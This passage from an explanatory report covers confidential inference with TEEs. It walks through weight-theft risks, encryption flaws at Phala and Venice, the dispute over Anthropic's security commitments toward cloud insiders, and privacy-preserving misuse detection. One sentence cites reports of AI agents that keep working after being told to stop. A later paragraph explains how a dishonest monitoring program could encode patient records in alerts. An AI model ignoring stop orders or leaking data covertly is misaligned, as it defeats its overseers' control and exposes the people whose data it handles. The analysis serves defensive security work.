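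Debug mode is the closest match among the paper's introduced risks. In both cases, a setting meant for developers removes protection that customers think they have. Checking the attestation helps only if the attestation shows whether the setting is on and the customer's software refuses to send anything when it is.

Phala had reported a separate incident in June. According to its *Security incident notice* (2026), a flaw in its cloud interface let an attacker change some customers' confidential virtual machines and add a malicious script that ran before launch. The script may have read secrets the machines decrypted after starting. Phala patched the flaw, notified the affected customers and advised them to replace the machines and any secrets stored in them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had warned that an attacker could substitute a malicious TEE if nobody checks what is loaded. The June attacker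 altered existing machines instead of replacing them, but the danger is much the same because secrets can reach code the customer never approved.

Venice, which resells access to models on services such as Phala's, had a different weakness. It offers end-to-end encryption, which in principle lets only the user and the TEE read a conversation. A researcher who writes as KTibow found that the key for encrypting the answer is sent outside the encrypted part of the request, and that Venice's server rewrites this field every time. A Venice employee, or an intruder on its servers, could therefore substitute another key and read the answer. KTibow also argued that the same flaw could expose the earlier conversation. Miller reports this as a possible backdoor, not a known theft.

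In the paper's reference design, the hardware signs the TEE's public key, so the host can't swap it without detection. Protecting the answer requires an equivalent safeguard for the user's key, which Venice's format did not provide. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say only that answers work the same way in reverse. Elsewhere, they list traffic interception as an introduced risk and warn about the unencrypted portions of encrypted protocols, which describes this case well. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's, had examined the same code without noticing the flaw.

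### If the encryption itself breaks

Even if all four premises hold, the weights could leak if someone broke the encryption that protects them in storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list breakthroughs against algorithms such as AES-GCM among the systemic risks, whether they come from new mathematics, more computing power or quantum computers.

In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, a thief copies the encrypted weights from cloud storage and keeps them until a way to decrypt them appears, such as a flaw in the encryption algorithm or a later break-in at the key management service (KMS). Changing the key after the theft doesn't protect the stolen copy, because the old key still decrypts it.

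Besides the weights, an attacker could collect the encrypted data key, which the host relays each time a TEE starts. If the attacker later broke the public-key encryption, they would have the data key without having to break AES-GCM. A hospital's records could be exposed in the same way if the host saved them on their way into the TEE. Those records can remain sensitive for a patient's whole life, whereas an old model may lose most of its commercial value within a few years.

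If someone breaks a cryptographic algorithm, the developer can re-encrypt its stored weights with another and change how its KMS communicates, but only the chip maker can change how a processor signs attestations.

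## What the design adds to weight security and where it is in use

RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends TEEs for any model that needs SL4 or SL5. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize it, RAND sets three conditions:

- The TEE includes protections against physical attacks.
- The TEE itself generates and stores the key that encrypts the weights.
- Auditors check and sign the TEE's code in advance. They have to establish that it does not leak the weights and uses them only as the AI workload requires.

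The design can meet the condition on code through attestation and reproducible builds. It meets the condition on keys only if the developer puts the KMS inside the TEE. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the developer may want to isolate the weights even from itself, beginning at the start of training.

Whether a system meets the condition on physical attacks depends on its hardware. Intel and AMD exclude attacks like TEE.fail from those their chips are meant to stop, so a company that followed the paper exactly on current Intel or AMD servers would still fall short of SL4.

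The design still adds a lot of protection against remote attackers. An intruder who steals an administrator's password from another country can't attach a device to a server's memory, but in an ordinary inference service they might be able to copy the weights from memory without one. If the service uses a TEE and the stolen password can't change the key policy, the intruder would get only encrypted data unless they also found a flaw in the TEE or its code.

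### Ways around the TEE

Besides insecure backups, other copies of the weights exist outside the TEE. Developers save a model repeatedly during training in case a run fails, and researchers may keep more copies for experiments.

A customer can also reproduce much of what a model does without its weights. In distillation, the customer sends the model many prompts, records the answers and trains another model to imitate them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call for defenses against attempts to extract the weights and architecture from a deployed model, but distillation needs neither. Encryption can't prevent distillation, because the customer is entitled to read the answers. Confidential inference may make it harder to detect, because a developer that cannot read prompts has to rely on clues such as how many requests an account sends and who pays for them.

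### The dispute over cloud insiders

In November 2025, five months after the paper came out, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, alleged that Anthropic was probably breaking its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable. Version 2.2 of the policy required strong protection against theft for models at a level called ASL-3, including theft by corporate espionage teams.

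Habryka's argument, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), has four steps:

1. The policy makes no exception for espionage teams at the companies that host Claude.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in many of their ordinary data centers.
3. An executive at one of these companies could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the servers, for example by having someone alter the access logs.
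4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

For the last step, Habryka cited the confidential inference paper. He wrote that most of its measures were not standard practice in data centers, and he took its publication as a sign that Anthropic's cloud providers did not fully comply with them. In a related thread, he argued that Anthropic had implicitly admitted this by calling for the changes. The paper is weak evidence of noncompliance, since it describes no particular data center and a company can publish a design it has already begun to use. TEE.fail, which researchers had disclosed the month before, supports the fourth step better, at least for Intel and AMD servers.

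Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the policy did not cover Habryka's scenario because a May 2025 update had excluded "sophisticated insiders." He also doubted that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. At AI's current level, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

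Habryka and Karnofsky then argued about the word "insider." The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Habryka took this to mean perhaps 50 to 100 of Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that including the cloud companies' staff would bring the number to between 2,000 and 3,000, none of whom the policy would protect against. Karnofsky answered that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights and was not sure why the policy was worded differently.

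Under that answer, the policy again covered most cloud employees, because they can reach the machines but are not authorized to use the weights. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them too, though he said he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security.

The remaining disagreement was technical, and there was little public evidence to settle it. In the related thread, Dave Kasten pressed Habryka to name a specific attack. As Kasten understood it, the weights were already running in a locked-down TEE that received keys only as needed, inside a building designed to limit what insiders could do. The same cloud companies also handle top-secret work for the US government. Habryka replied that an executive could go to a server and read the weights from the connection to its memory, and that Claude did not run only in the top-secret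 facilities.

Another commenter pointed to Nitro, the system that isolates customers' virtual machines on Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* states that no AWS employee or system has any way to read those machines' memory. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine such claims. This is good evidence that Nitro would stop a rogue administrator, but weaker evidence that it would stop a theft ordered by Amazon's leadership, because Amazon controls both the buildings and the design of Nitro.

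People also disagreed about motive. Habryka thought it about 50 percent likely that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about 6 percent likely that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain. Habryka answered with a hypothetical. Suppose 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude raises its chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is 10 percent. The expected gain is then

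0.30 × 0.10 = 3 percent of the company's value.

With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the theft would be profitable on average unless getting caught cost more than 3 ÷ 0.10 = 30 percent of that value. If better monitoring raised the chance to 30 percent, a loss of more than 10 percent would make the theft unprofitable on average. Imperfect protection can therefore deter a cloud company if it makes theft easier to detect. Hodak rejected this reasoning altogether because the theft would be a crime that could send executives to prison.

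One commenter on the post questioned whether strong weight security is desirable. They argued that a company may hesitate to spend $100 billion training a model that its rivals can steal, which could slow a race between developers. Others could also use stolen weights to check whether a secretly developed model threatened them, though the commenter conceded that this was a terrible substitute for real audits. Theft would also give the model to the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to keep out.

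Habryka suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception for major cloud providers to the policy, or at least define "insider" clearly. Anthropic has since made much larger changes. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version drops many earlier commitments, and Karnofsky, who advocated the change, prefers aspirational goals to specific promises. Whether or not Anthropic broke version 2.2, its wording is no longer a reliable guide to what Anthropic promises now.

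### A building designed for secrecy

RAND has since proposed a different way to protect models from the most capable states. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built facilities that would meet SL5 and let very few people in, whereas confidential inference tries to make an ordinary data center safe to use even if its operator is hostile.

The proposed facility is divided into strictly separated parts. Data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, control what passes between networks. The designers would give each component as few features as possible and use formal methods (mathematical proofs that a design behaves as specified) for the most critical ones.

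These choices address two weaknesses of confidential inference on rented servers. Restricted access makes it harder to attach a device to the memory, and fixed software means auditors don't have to review a new version every few weeks. But fixed software also rules out the frequent updates that have made confidential GPUs faster, and limited connectivity would be a serious problem for a public chat service. RAND therefore recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

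In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. It now says proven technologies are enough to build an SL5 facility, but it recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next steps. A developer could keep its most dangerous model in such a facility and serve the others from TEEs in ordinary clouds.

### Where confidential inference is in use

Apple, Google and Meta already run versions of confidential inference in production, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. Cohere offers an encrypted version of Model Vault, its hosting service. Phala, NEAR AI and similar companies have a tiny share of the market. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5 percent, or 125 billion, of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day.

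OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25, 2026, that the company had begun testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service handles prompts in "attested confidential environments" and that OpenAI is adding capacity for a wider release but has not set a date. The product is still in alpha and has no published price, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

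OpenAI appears to have wider plans. Its job posting *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes a team that uses TEEs and end-to-end encryption to build features for ChatGPT, for the API through which other companies use its models, and for future consumer devices. The stated aim is to keep users' data private even from OpenAI. Both news reports on Private Inference also describe it as protection for customers' data, and neither mentions the weights.

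Anthropic co-wrote the design, but Clinton declined to discuss partnerships, so it is unclear whether Claude runs in TEEs on any of the three clouds. Kasten believed that it did. The LessWrong post on private AI clouds guessed that Anthropic was likely building such a system.

### Detecting misuse without reading prompts

The paper's optional checks should let the hospital confirm that the system uses its records only for inference and does not save, copy or log them "in a way that allows subsequent access." This limit on retention conflicts with the common practice of keeping users' conversations for a while to look for patterns of misuse.

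A filter that checks one request at a time needs no stored data, but it can miss an attack spread over many requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also describes attackers who coordinate across several accounts and AI agents that keep working after being told to stop.

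Anthropic at first chose to keep the data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that business customers had to accept 30-day data retention to use two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That could rule out the models for a hospital with strict rules on patient records.

OpenAI announced its alternative, Private Safety Processing, the same month. The customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems check for patterns across related interactions. When they find one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the problem but does not see the content. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content, for instance to appeal a suspension. The one exception to the rule against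 human review is that OpenAI keeps flagged images for its staff to check, because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

The announcement does not mention TEEs, but something still has to decrypt the conversations to analyze them, and a TEE would be a natural place to do it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safety checks. Miller counts OpenAI's later white paper on Private Safety Processing among the forerunners of Private Inference. Neither the talk nor Miller's account establishes that the checks run in TEEs.

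If they did, the hospital could verify the checking program's attestation before sending any records. The program could keep an encrypted history that only approved code could decrypt, and send the developer only alerts. The hospital would still need someone to audit the program, because even a short alert can carry hidden information. An alert with 16 possible categories and four levels of severity can take 64 values, which amounts to 6 bits. A dishonest program could therefore encode a 1,000-byte patient record, or 8,000 bits, in 1,334 alerts. Limiting the number of alerts would slow such a leak, but it could also hide real misuse.

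Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. 凤凰网 reports that the data stays in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated monitoring sends its findings directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Anthropic does not charge for the feature, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and data transfer. Anthropic planned to make it fully available later in the autumn.

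The report does not say whether Enterprise Frontier Safeguards uses TEEs, and storing data under the customer's own keys does not require them.

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is, say, a hospital and one of its employees is misusing its account. It is less effective when the customer is the attacker, because someone else then has to find out and cut off access. OpenAI can still do this because it receives the category and severity of each problem, but it can't check whether an alert is a false alarm unless the customer agrees to share the conversation.
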